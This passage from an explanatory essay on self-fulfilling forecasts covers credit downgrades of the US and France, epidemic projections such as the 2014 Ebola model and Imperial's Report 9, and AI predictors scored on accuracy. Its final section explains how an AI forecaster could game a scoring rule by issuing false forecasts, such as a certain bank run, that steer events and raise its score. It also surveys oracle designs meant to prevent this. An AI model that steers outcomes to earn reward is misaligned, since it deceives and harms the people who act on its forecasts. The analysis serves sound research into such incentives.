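| Borrower | Agency | Outlook turned negative | Downgrade | Approximate warning |
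|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Moody's | November 2023 | May 2025 | 18 months |
| France | Fitch | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months |
| France | S&P | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| France | KBRA | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months |

The timing of S&P's downgrade was still a surprise. It came six weeks before S&P's next scheduled date for France, which was 28 November according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Fitch downgrades France*. S&P thought uncertainty about the public finances remained high even though the government had just submitted its draft budget (Newsquawk's *S&P lowers France ratings to 'A+' from 'AA-'* (2025)).

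Hardly anyone had to sell US bonds, because US bank capital rules give them a risk weight of zero whatever their rating, and many investment mandates name them explicitly. On the Monday after Moody's announcement, the thirty-year yield briefly rose above 5%, but the ten-year yield ended the day only a few hundredths of a percentage point higher. The ten-year yield rose by more on the Wednesday, when an auction of twenty-year bonds went badly and Congress was debating a costly tax bill. When S&P downgraded the United States in 2011, yields fell on the next trading day because frightened investors bought US bonds.

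The French downgrades had little immediate effect either. Ten-year yields moved by only a few hundredths of a percentage point after each of the two larger agencies downgraded France. EU banks can generally hold French government bonds without setting aside capital for credit risk, and the ECB applies the same discounts to government bonds rated anywhere from AAA to A−. The funds most likely to be forced to sell were those that required a double-A rating from at least two of the three large agencies, but there was no visible wave of selling.

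This fits the view that long warnings and looser rules make downgrades less harmful, but the evidence is weak. Investors had seen the same deficits as the agencies, and both countries were rated so far above junk that the downgrades did not test the legal cut-offs that matter most for a government.

### France in 2026

French borrowing costs rose much more in the following year, although none of the three large agencies lowered the country's rating again. The ten-year yield rose from about 3.4% in mid-October 2025 to a peak of 5.14% on 22 October 2026. Part of the rise was international. The World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026) describes an August sell-off that also raised yields in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain. But the gap between French and German yields roughly doubled, from about 0.8 percentage points to more than 1.6, as investors worried about the budget, a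 divided parliament and violent protests.

The Rio Times' *France's Borrowing Rate Tops 5%* (2026) reported that France's bond yield passed 5% two days before a scheduled Moody's review. Moody's then surprised some analysts by keeping its rating at Aa3, the equivalent of AA−. On the next trading day the yield fell 0.045 percentage points to 4.98%. The decision probably helped, but the weekend's protests had also been calmer and oil prices had slipped, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French bond selloff eases as country spared ratings downgrade* (2026).

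Moody's based its decision partly on an assumption that France's financing costs would ease somewhat in the next few months, which depended in part on how investors reacted to the decision. Keeping the rating made the assumption a little more likely to come true, and a downgrade might have helped to prove it wrong.

Fitch was more pessimistic a week later. It had kept France's outlook stable in August but changed it to negative on 30 October, citing higher borrowing costs, weaker growth and a wider deficit. It expected interest payments to rise from 2.5% of GDP in 2025 to 3.3% in 2028 (Morningstar's *Fitch Lowers France's Outlook to Negative From Stable* (2026)). S&P followed on 27 November and also mentioned rising interest costs, so all three large agencies then had a negative outlook on France (Xinhua's *France : S&P maintient la note souveraine à "A+"* (2026)).

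Agencies were now worsening outlooks partly because yields had risen, which could raise yields further. A rough calculation suggests that the agencies' contribution to this loop is small at first. France's public debt was 115.7% of GDP in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Fitch revises France's IDRs outlook to negative* (2026). The calculation assumes that an eighth of this debt comes due each year, that France also borrows 5.5% of GDP to cover its deficit, and that a downgrade permanently adds 0.1 percentage points to yields. The government then borrows about 20% of GDP in the first year, at an extra cost of 0.02% of GDP. The extra cost reaches about 0.12% once France has refinanced all its debt, which takes eight years, whereas Enron had only days to respond.

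A rise of 1.5 points would cost fifteen times as much, or about 0.3% of GDP in the first year. An agency could contribute to a rise that large if its downgrade persuaded investors that others were about to leave. There was little sign of this in 2025 and 2026, when markets mostly moved before the agencies did.

A government close to junk would be a harder test. Dinulescu (2026) considered what a downgrade to junk would do to Romania's borrowing costs in *Ce ar însemna pentru România o retrogradare în categoria junk*. Losing investment grade can push a government's bonds out of major indices, and funds that track those indices then have to sell, whatever their managers think of the country.

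## How do epidemic modellers handle projections that people act on?

A credit downgrade can help cause the default it warns of, but epidemic projections usually make the outcome they warn of less likely. A high projected death toll can frighten people into staying at home and governments into closing schools, so that fewer people die than projected. Modellers normally hope for this. As a result, a projection that helped save many lives can look badly wrong when compared with the actual number of deaths.

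Some of this feedback would exist without any projection, because people also react to the deaths they hear about.

### An epidemic in which people react to deaths

Simple epidemic models divide a population into people who are susceptible, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. In an invented example, a disease spreads through a region of one million people. Each infected person is infectious for five days and would infect 0.5 others a day if everyone else were susceptible, so each early case leads to 2.5 more. One in a hundred infected people dies.

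Let S be the share of the population that is still susceptible and I the share that is infectious. A fifth of infectious people stop being infectious each day and 1% of those die, so the number of daily deaths is

d = 1,000,000 × I × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2,000 × I.

If nobody reacts, the share of the population that becomes infected each day is 0.5 × S × I. Now suppose people reduce their contacts as deaths rise, so that this share becomes

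0.5 × S × I / (1 + d/20).

Contacts then fall by half when there are 20 deaths a day, and by two-thirds when there are 40. The epidemic peaks when each infectious person infects exactly one other. The table gives the results for this reaction and for a weaker and a stronger one.

| Daily deaths at which contacts halve | Peak daily deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts never change | 467 | 8,900 |
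| 40 | 48 | 6,200 |
| 20 | 26 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 14 | 6,050 |

If people halve their contacts when there are 20 deaths a day, the peak is 94% lower than if nobody reacted, but total deaths fall by only about a third. People relax as deaths decline, so the disease keeps spreading until about 60% of the population has had it. After the peak, daily deaths take about five months to halve, compared with nine days if nobody reacts. The delay can still save many lives if a vaccine arrives in the meantime.

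The height of the peak depends mainly on how many deaths people will tolerate, which a modeller cannot measure at the start. When there is one death a day, contacts in the middle case have fallen by only 5% and all four epidemics look much the same, even though their peaks will differ by a factor of more than 30.

The example also assumes that people react at once. Deaths from Covid-19 typically came about three weeks after infection, and infections that double every four days grow 38-fold in that time. People who wait for deaths before they react will be late, but a projection can warn them sooner.

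### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014, Ebola was spreading quickly in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases (*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, 2014). The figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behavior, as CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) also explained. By 20 January, the World Health Organization had counted about 19,000 cases in the two countries.

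The January figure came from extending the trend in cases reported up to late August. Cases were doubling roughly every 20 days, and the model put the total at 8,000 by the end of September. Just over six more doublings turn that into 550,000. If cases had doubled every 30 days, the same calculation would have given about 106,000. The correction for unreported cases was also shaky. The team compared the model's figure for hospital beds in use on a single day with experts' estimates, and multiplied all the case numbers by the ratio, 2.5.

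The model did well over short periods, and its estimates for mid-September were within 9% of the reported cases in both countries. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but the January figure was for a date almost five months after their data ended.

They also published projections of what would happen if governments and aid agencies acted. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a lower risk of transmission by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In one version, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if treatment began expanding on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. If it began two months later, there were 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January, when the projection ended. Their report said that the highest projections would become "very unlikely" if governments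 delivered the help they had recently promised. CDC did not expect 1.4 million cases, so it was wrong to quote that figure as its forecast.

*Ebola in West Africa*, CDC's 2015 account, credits the model with making the international response faster and larger. CDC was judging its own work, and the dates leave its claim uncertain. *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola* estimates that control efforts expanded from 5 September in Liberia, about three weeks before CDC published its projection, and from 8 October in Sierra Leone. But *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* dates the sharp fall in Liberian transmission to mid-October, so the projection would have had some time to make a difference. Officials may also have seen earlier versions of it.

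Part of the gap was probably ordinary error. If cases had kept doubling every 20 days after the end of September, the two countries would have had about 19,000 by 25 October. The World Health Organization's count for all of West Africa on that date was 10,141, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, though many cases went unreported. The response also fell short of CDC's target. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* estimates that 55% of Liberian patients were in treatment units or lower-risk settings between late September and the end of October. The Liberian epidemic began to decline anyway, perhaps because people had become more careful in ways the projection didn't account for.

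### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published its ninth report on Covid-19. Report 9 projected that if neither the government nor the public responded, roughly four-fifths of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 1% of those infected would die, or about 510,000 people. Measures to slow the epidemic without stopping it might halve deaths, but patients would still need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The team therefore recommended suppression, which meant reducing infections to a low level and keeping them there.

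van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, describe three routes by which the report may have changed the epidemic. The first was through scientific advice. In early March, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was setting out options. It discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it recommended closing schools immediately. One chart in the paper showed the demand for intensive care far above the number of beds, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggested that some members may not have grasped the size of the gap before.

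The second route was through policy. The government abandoned its strategy on the day the report came out and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. The third was through individuals, who may have seen the figures in the news and become more careful. Van Basshuysen and colleagues call this route more speculative than the other two.

Report 9 can easily be given too much credit, even for the first two. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson said that SAGE had never relied on Imperial alone. Italy had already been in lockdown for a week, and British hospitals were filling up. The government would probably have tightened its policy soon anyway, but the epidemic was doubling every few days, so even a short delay would have mattered.

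Far fewer than 510,000 people died in the first wave, and critics took this as proof that the model was too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the figure was a projection of what would happen if nobody responded, and that people then responded to it. An unconditional forecast of 510,000 deaths becomes false if people respond by preventing them, but a conditional projection can still be correct.

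This defence does not cover all of Report 9, which also projected the effects of specific measures, and those effects depended on how people behaved. The report's model, CovidSim, simulates individuals who meet at home, school, work and elsewhere. A later analysis found that how far social distancing reduces contacts was one of the three inputs that most influenced the results. People can follow the same rule in very different ways. Under a German rule that let a household meet one other person, someone could see a different friend every evening or the same friend every time. Their choice depends partly on how dangerous they think the virus is, and so perhaps on the projections.

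Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, criticises the model for treating such reactions as fixed percentages. People comply, get tired, look for exceptions and change their minds. Some medical inputs were also rough. The assumption that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care came from early cases and a personal communication from one professor.

A projection can also affect how people receive the next one. In autumn 2020, SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy over Report 9 may have contributed to the refusal.

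### How much did people change without orders?

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone records to track visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May 2020. They compared businesses in the same commuting area across state or county borders where only one side had a shutdown order. Visits fell by about 60% overall, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of this. People had begun to stay away before the orders took effect. Visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and customers moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones.

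This is good evidence for the kind of feedback in the invented epidemic. It does not isolate the effect of projections, because the same people also heard about deaths, saw pictures from Italian hospitals and got instructions from their employers. If a projection made everyone in the country equally cautious, a comparison across a border could not detect that effect. The method may also understate the effect of orders, since an order in one county can alarm people in the next.

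Lockdowns may still have been useful despite this result. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, so they give too little weight to the danger of infecting others. In the invented epidemic, too, voluntary caution lowered the peak much more than it lowered the total.

### Separating forecasts from projections

Epidemic modellers now try to distinguish forecasts from conditional projections. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance from 2025 for US health departments, starts from this distinction. Forecasts usually cover a few weeks and can help a hospital decide how many nurses it needs next week. Conditional projections cover several months and rest on assumptions about things like vaccination or restrictions, so a government choosing between two vaccination policies can compare a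 projection for each.

The distinction is easy to lose in public. "Up to 1.4 million cases" fits in a headline, and the condition often does not.

British officials also use a "reasonable worst case", a scenario that is bad but plausible enough to prepare for. SAGE received one in May 2020, in SPI-M-O's *COVID-19 reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020). SPI-M-O is the group of academics who modelled the pandemic for SAGE. A worst case helps officials decide how much equipment to store, because running out is worse than having some left over.

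Calling a projection a worst case can encourage people to dismiss it, though. In November 2025 Hallett, the chair of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, wrote in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four of the UK's governments knew in early 2020 that the worst case was up to 80% of the population infected and very many deaths. They still failed to act with urgency, and Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". Report 9 soon projected close to 80% infected as the ordinary outcome if nobody controlled the virus, so calling that figure a worst case probably made it sound less likely than it was.

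Worst cases can also mislead in the other direction. At the press conference announcing England's second lockdown on 31 October 2020, officials showed a chart in which one scenario reached about 4,000 deaths a day. That scenario's assumptions were already several weeks old, and the statistics regulator criticised the government for not promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind such figures.

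### Combining several teams

One team's projection depends on that team's assumptions, so several countries combined results from many teams. From about May 2020, SPI-M-O used statistical methods to combine estimates of the current state of the epidemic from at least three models and often more than ten, according to the UK government. Before that, the groups had agreed on a range informally, which gives them more opportunity to adjust their estimates towards each other's, as pollsters do when they herd.

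In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley (2022) describes SPI-M-O's job as supplying evidence, not choosing policies. This makes it harder for a modeller's preferred policy to influence the figures. The separation was weaker in March 2020, when Report 9 called suppression the only viable strategy.

The United States collected forecasts for one to four weeks ahead through the Forecast Hub, and projections for three months to a year ahead through a separate Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020. In a typical round, the organisers and public health officials chose two uncertain factors and two levels of each, which gave four scenarios. For example, they could combine fast or slow vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario. As with the Bank of England's recent scenarios, readers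 could see how the outlook depended on the assumptions.

The Hub combined the teams' results by averaging the probabilities they gave to each outcome, which preserved their disagreements. If one team expects 100 to 200 deaths and another expects 400 to 500, this method produces a range of roughly 100 to 500. Averaging the ends of the two ranges would give 250 to 350, which both teams think unlikely. From the fourth round, the Hub also left out the highest and lowest values.

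### Scoring a projection when its assumptions fail

A projection can miss because its assumptions did not hold or because the model was bad. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate these causes for the 14 rounds of projections that the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022.

They first checked the assumptions. They had enough data to judge 19 of the 28 uncertain factors. For 14 of those, the true value lay between the Hub's two levels for at least half of the period, or at the end if the scenario specified only a final value. New variants caused the most trouble. In seven rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub cancelled another round before release because Omicron had made it obsolete.

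They then scored the projections only for periods in which the assumptions had roughly held. They dropped every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario closest to what happened, or two if they were equally close. This left 292 weeks to score.

Their main score rewards ranges that are narrow but still contain the outcome. For a single 95% range, the score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If hospitals admit 1,100 patients in a week, a range of 800 to 1,000 scores 200 + 40 × 100 = 4,200, while a range of 700 to 1,200 scores 500. The researchers combined such scores for several ranges.

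| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Outcomes inside the Hub's combined 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Hub's score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's score relative to a four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Individual teams were far too confident, and combining their projections corrected about two-thirds to three-quarters of the shortfall. In the last two rows, a figure below 1 means the Hub did better. The Hub clearly beat the assumption that numbers would not change. It did worse than forecasts made four weeks before each date, but those could use much more recent data.

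The Hub was poor at anticipating turning points. Its middle projection correctly classified a trend as rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It identified only 24% of the increases, the changes hospitals most need to know about. The rounds before the Delta wave scored worst, though they did show that a new wave was likely.

This scoring method is fairer than comparing every scenario with reality, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose the best scenarios afterwards, which gives the Hub an advantage over forecasters who had to commit to one outlook. They also found that the scenarios closest to reality scored best in only 57% of comparisons, so some projections were accurate despite wrong assumptions. A stricter test would be to rerun the old models with the assumptions that turned out to be true.

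The evaluation also provides the least evidence on how people's responses to projections change the outcome. Several early rounds had scenarios with stronger and weaker restrictions, but the researchers lacked the data to judge which had come closest to reality. They could establish how many people had been vaccinated but not how cautious people had been, and they suspected that changes in behaviour were one reason the Hub missed the Delta wave.

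### Putting behaviour into the models

A modeller could include the public's reaction in the model, much as some central banks work out their interest-rate path and inflation forecast together. Van Basshuysen and colleagues favour this, and point to work that economists and epidemiologists had begun by 2020. But the modeller has to estimate the reaction before most of it has happened, and it changes as people get tired or lose trust.

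Modellers can use mobile phone data to track how much people are moving around, or they can calculate people's reaction from the state of the epidemic, as the invented example does. Phone data record only past behaviour, not how people will behave next month. Modellers can project a calculated reaction into the future, but they have to assume how strongly people respond.

Epidemic models that include behaviour mostly represent people's reaction to the disease. Their reaction to the projection itself is harder to include, because a modeller would need to know how many people will see the projection and believe it. There are also few past cases in which a projection changed while the news about the epidemic did not, so the projection's separate effect is hard to estimate.

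Shared software may at least help teams start collecting evidence sooner. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, also from 2025, describes common tools for running hubs. It cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would be useful in the next emergency.

### The UK inquiry's own projection

The inquiry found that the advice to ministers lacked proper economic and social modelling, as Prime Minister Starmer (2025) told Parliament. Ministers could see projected deaths for different policies but had nothing comparable for lost schooling or jobs. Hallett also criticised the slogan "following the science" for giving the false impression that scientists were making the decisions, which led to threats against some of them. One of the inquiry's main lessons was that governments need to plan for several scenarios.

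The UK Covid-19 Inquiry itself presented a modelled estimate with too much certainty. It concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier, and its summary said modelling had "established" that this would have reduced deaths in England by 48% up to 1 July, or about 23,000. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) said that modelling "shows" this. But nobody can observe what would have happened, and the answer depends on what people would have done without an order. Many had already reduced their contacts in the week before the lockdown.

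In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* raised the wording with the inquiry. *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the reply from the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on later summaries. The letter added that the academic paper behind the figure had not made clear that it allowed for voluntary changes before the lockdown. The regulator had confirmed this with Ferguson. The inquiry did not withdraw its conclusion about timing, which also rested on other evidence.

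### Should a model get credit for the good it does?

The invented disease can show why this question is difficult. Suppose people now react to a published projection of peak daily deaths instead of to the deaths themselves, and they reduce their contacts by the same amount throughout. If the projection is P, they divide their normal contacts by 1 + P/467, so a projection of 467 halves them.

| Published peak | Actual peak |
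|---|---|
| 934 | No epidemic |
| 467 | 43 |
| 209 | 209 |
| 43 | 403 |

The only fixed point, where the published projection matches the peak that follows, is about 209. A modeller who wants to be right would publish that figure, but the peak would then be almost five times as high as if the modeller had published 467. Publishing 467 is also honest if the modeller presents it as the peak that would occur if nobody reacted. Publishing 934 would prevent the epidemic, but that figure is false under any assumption in the model.

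van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that accuracy should not be the only standard. They compare a modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and gets more exercise. If he changes his habits and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent. By the same reasoning, people may count it in a model's favour that it helped to avert a disaster. But they reject "wishful modelling", which would rule out 934. On their view, the effects of a model may influence how people judge it afterwards, but not how modellers build it, choose it or use it.

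The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that modellers should get credit even afterwards. Restrictions cause harm, and governments use models to find out whether the benefits outweigh it. If modellers produce a frightening figure because they have already decided that people should stay at home, the model cannot help anyone make that decision. Winsberg also argues that the practice would damage trust in science and replace the public's values with the modellers'. He quotes other academics who suggested that exaggerated projections had been useful in spurring leaders to act or encouraging better hygiene.

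The two sides agree that modellers should not exaggerate. They differ on whether modellers can be praised for the good effects of their projections without the praise influencing their work. That seems doubtful, because modellers who expect praise for averting disasters have a reason to choose the more alarming of two defensible assumptions, and may do so without noticing. The comparison with a doctor is also weaker than it looks, because a patient bears most of the burden of changing his habits, while a lockdown places a large burden on people who had little to fear from the virus.

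Winsberg also thinks the defence of Report 9 is too convenient. Some people always change their behaviour, so if a projection applies only when nobody does, no outcome can count against it. Winsberg suggests looking at places with mild restrictions, such as Sweden and Florida, and finds that the Imperial models were too pessimistic about them. This is useful evidence about how well the models predict what happens under mild restrictions, but weaker evidence about the projection of 510,000 deaths, because Swedes and Floridians also became more cautious on their own.

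But if people always react, a scenario in which nobody does is a poor baseline for judging a policy. In the first invented epidemic, 8,900 people die if nobody reacts and about 6,100 die if people react to deaths. A government that compared its lockdown with the first figure would credit the lockdown with saving about 2,800 lives that people would have saved anyway by being careful. A projection without reactions can serve as a warning, but a government weighing costs and benefits also needs one that includes voluntary caution.

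Exaggeration can also make later warnings less effective. If people feel misled and reduce their contacts by a third instead of a half when they next see a projection of 467, the peak will be 187 instead of 43. An honest conditional projection can have the same effect if people remember the number but not the condition.

A government can also try to control the reaction by withholding the figures. SAGE's advice became public only from 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. The inquiry recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice during an emergency as early as possible. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) broadly agreed but kept the option of holding back advice that could "drive unintended or harmful outcomes". This may sometimes be justified, such as when a projection is likely to start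 panic buying. But the government would decide which advice to hold back, and it might have withheld Report 9 on these grounds, since the report implied that the existing strategy would lead to about a quarter of a million deaths.

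## What does scoring an AI predictor on accuracy reward?

Accuracy is only part of the job for central banks, which have inflation targets to meet, and for epidemic modellers, who usually hope that people will act on their warnings. But a company may train an AI predictor on accuracy alone, because accuracy is easy to measure once the outcome is known. This training rewards honesty if the forecasts cannot affect events, but if they can, it may also reward forecasts that make events easier to predict.

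### Why honesty normally scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and her employer pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports 70%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100%, she can expect 0.7, so she expects to earn more by exaggerating.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which an honest report has the highest expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. If every other report has a lower expected score, the rule is strictly proper. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no question is

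1 − 2(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule the forecaster can expect 0.58 if she reports 70% and only 0.40 if she reports 100%.

If the true probability of the event is q, the quadratic score averages

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

Here (p − q)² is the forecast's error, and q(1 − q) is the event's uncertainty, which is greatest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster cannot change q, so she can improve her score only by reducing the error, which is zero when she reports q. A performative forecast changes q, so the forecaster can also improve her score by making the outcome more certain, even if this adds some error.

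### A false alarm with the best score

The bank in the first section had three correct forecasts of a run: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper's AI predictor reports 10%, the error is zero and the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the score averages 1 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.82. If it reports 90%, the error is also zero and the uncertainty is again 0.09, so the average score is the same.

Neither of these honest forecasts has the highest score. If the predictor reports 100%, the true probability is

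f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The error is (1 − 0.946)² ≈ 0.003 and the uncertainty is 0.946 × 0.054 ≈ 0.051. They sum to 0.054, so the average score is 1 − 2 × 0.054 = 0.892.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% scores best. A predictor that found this answer would announce that a run was certain, and would help to cause one. The best low forecast is about 3%, which is also false but makes the bank slightly safer than an honest 10% does. The high forecast scores better only because of the shape of this particular curve.

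The result also holds under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. This score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The penalty for a mistaken forecast of 100% is infinite, so the best report is lower, at about 97%. When the predictor reports 97%, the true probability is about 94%.

### How far from honest?

A small change in the forecast shows why honest reports rarely score best. As p rises, the average quadratic score changes at the rate

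4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) × (slope of f at p).

At a fixed point, f(p) − p is zero, so only the slope term remains. At the 90% forecast, that term is 1.6 × 0.64, or about 1.02, which is positive, so a slightly higher report scores better. At 10% it is −1.6 × 0.4 = −0.64, so a slightly lower report scores better. Except at 0% or 100%, a fixed point can have the highest score only if it is at 50% or the curve is flat there.

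Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth curves, the probability that a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% scores best is zero. The problem can arise even when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome and only one forecast would be correct.

The error can be large only if the forecast strongly influences the outcome. With the quadratic score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of f, which gives the true probability for each forecast, multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. Suppose the honest forecast is 80%, and each extra ten points on the forecast add two points to the true probability, so the slope is 0.2. The best-scoring forecast is then 90%, and the true probability is 82%.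 The error is 8 points, which equals the limit. If the forecast is self-defeating, with a slope of −0.2, the best-scoring forecast is about 76% and the true probability about 81%. The predictor understates the risk because this makes the event more likely and so more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random linear response functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

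For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows the maximum slope of f can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring report as close to the true probability as desired. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. If the slope can reach 0.5 and the designer wants errors of no more than about one percentage point, the penalty for the same misreport may have to be hundreds or thousands of times larger near two-thirds than near one-half. A model trained under such a rule might forecast poorly where the penalties were small.

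The repaired rule also still scores some honest forecasts higher than others. One version gives its highest score close to the highest fixed point, and its mirror image gives its highest score close to the lowest. For the bank, somebody would have to decide in advance that a run is bad and choose the version that leads to 10%.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the smallest error any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

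### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it produces. For the bank, the optimal forecast is a 100% chance of a run. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. The 100% forecast is not stable, because it produced a 94.6% chance of a run, and a forecast of 94.6% would have scored better on those outcomes. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

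Developers can aim for stability by improving the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, then releasing the new forecast, collecting new outcomes and repeating. In the expression for a small change, this training responds to just the term 4(f(p) − p), which is zero only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets can also end up close to fixed points if each trader has little influence on the price.

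In the bank example, full retraining of this kind uses the same calculation as the newspaper's daily corrections, so it ends at either 10% or 90%. This is an improvement because the predictor no longer gains from steering events towards certainty. But the starting point now determines whether the bank will probably fail, and the developers may have chosen that starting point for unrelated reasons.

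*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) that answers with a set of values. The set shrinks to the usual single estimate when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. This would stop the oracle from picking whichever self-fulfilling answer suited it, but a depositor who read that the risk was anywhere from 10% to 90% would still have to guess what the other depositors would do.

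Stability does not guarantee useful forecasts either. Perdomo proves that the randomised forecasts from the first section are also performatively stable when they pass enough checks against the alternatives. Yet in that section's test case, their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could have, compared with about 0.01 for always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100%.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as forecast them, while Oesterheld and colleagues see an incentive to steer as a danger. The test case gives some support to both views. Steering would make the outcome far more predictable, but a predictor would have the same error whether it steered the probability to 0% or to 100%. If the event were a student's graduation, it would score equally well whether nearly every student graduated or nearly every student dropped out. Perdomo's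 framework also lets a designer reward particular outcomes, but somebody then has to decide which ones.

### Would ordinary training produce a predictor that steers?

Developers can train a language model to forecast without giving it any chance to influence events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. The model saw only articles from before a cut-off date and received a reward based on what happened later. Training with a reward based on squared error lowered its average squared error on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. The events were over before training began, so the model could not have increased its reward by changing them.

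A proof about which forecast scores best is only a rough guide to what training will produce. Turtel and colleagues' experiment compared five strictly proper rules, all of which give honest forecasts the best expected score. The resulting models still differed in how well their probabilities matched actual frequencies and in how much their forecasts varied at random.

Training on past events may not prevent steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways it could still arise. A predictor might learn to compare possible answers by the score it expects each to earn. A company might keep whichever of several models had the best record in use, even if no model had learned to steer deliberately. Or a model trained only on history might learn to pursue high scores in general, and start steering events to get them once its answers could affect what happens. These are possibilities,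 not observations of deployed models, but they mean a developer cannot rule out steering just by checking the training data.

A predictor trained on history may also become less accurate once many people start to act on its forecasts, even if it has no tendency to steer outcomes. The outcomes in its training data came from a world in which nobody had read its forecasts.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

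The counterfactual oracle design removes the incentive to steer but leaves this last problem in place. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a mechanism that occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, with an automated system scoring the hidden answer once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. Since an unread answer cannot affect events, the best-scoring answer is an honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it.

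This is what earlier sections called a conditional projection, and its condition fails whenever somebody uses it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the consequences with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on the forecasts nobody read.

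The oracle correctly predicts that the best company would make a profit of 25 if nobody read the forecast. Once people read it, the profit is 0.7 × 25 + 0.6 × 25 = 32.5. A fixed point would be higher still, at 43.75, because 0.7 × 25 + 0.6 × 43.75 = 43.75. The oracle's answer is a useful baseline, but an investor who took it as a forecast of the actual profit would be badly misled.

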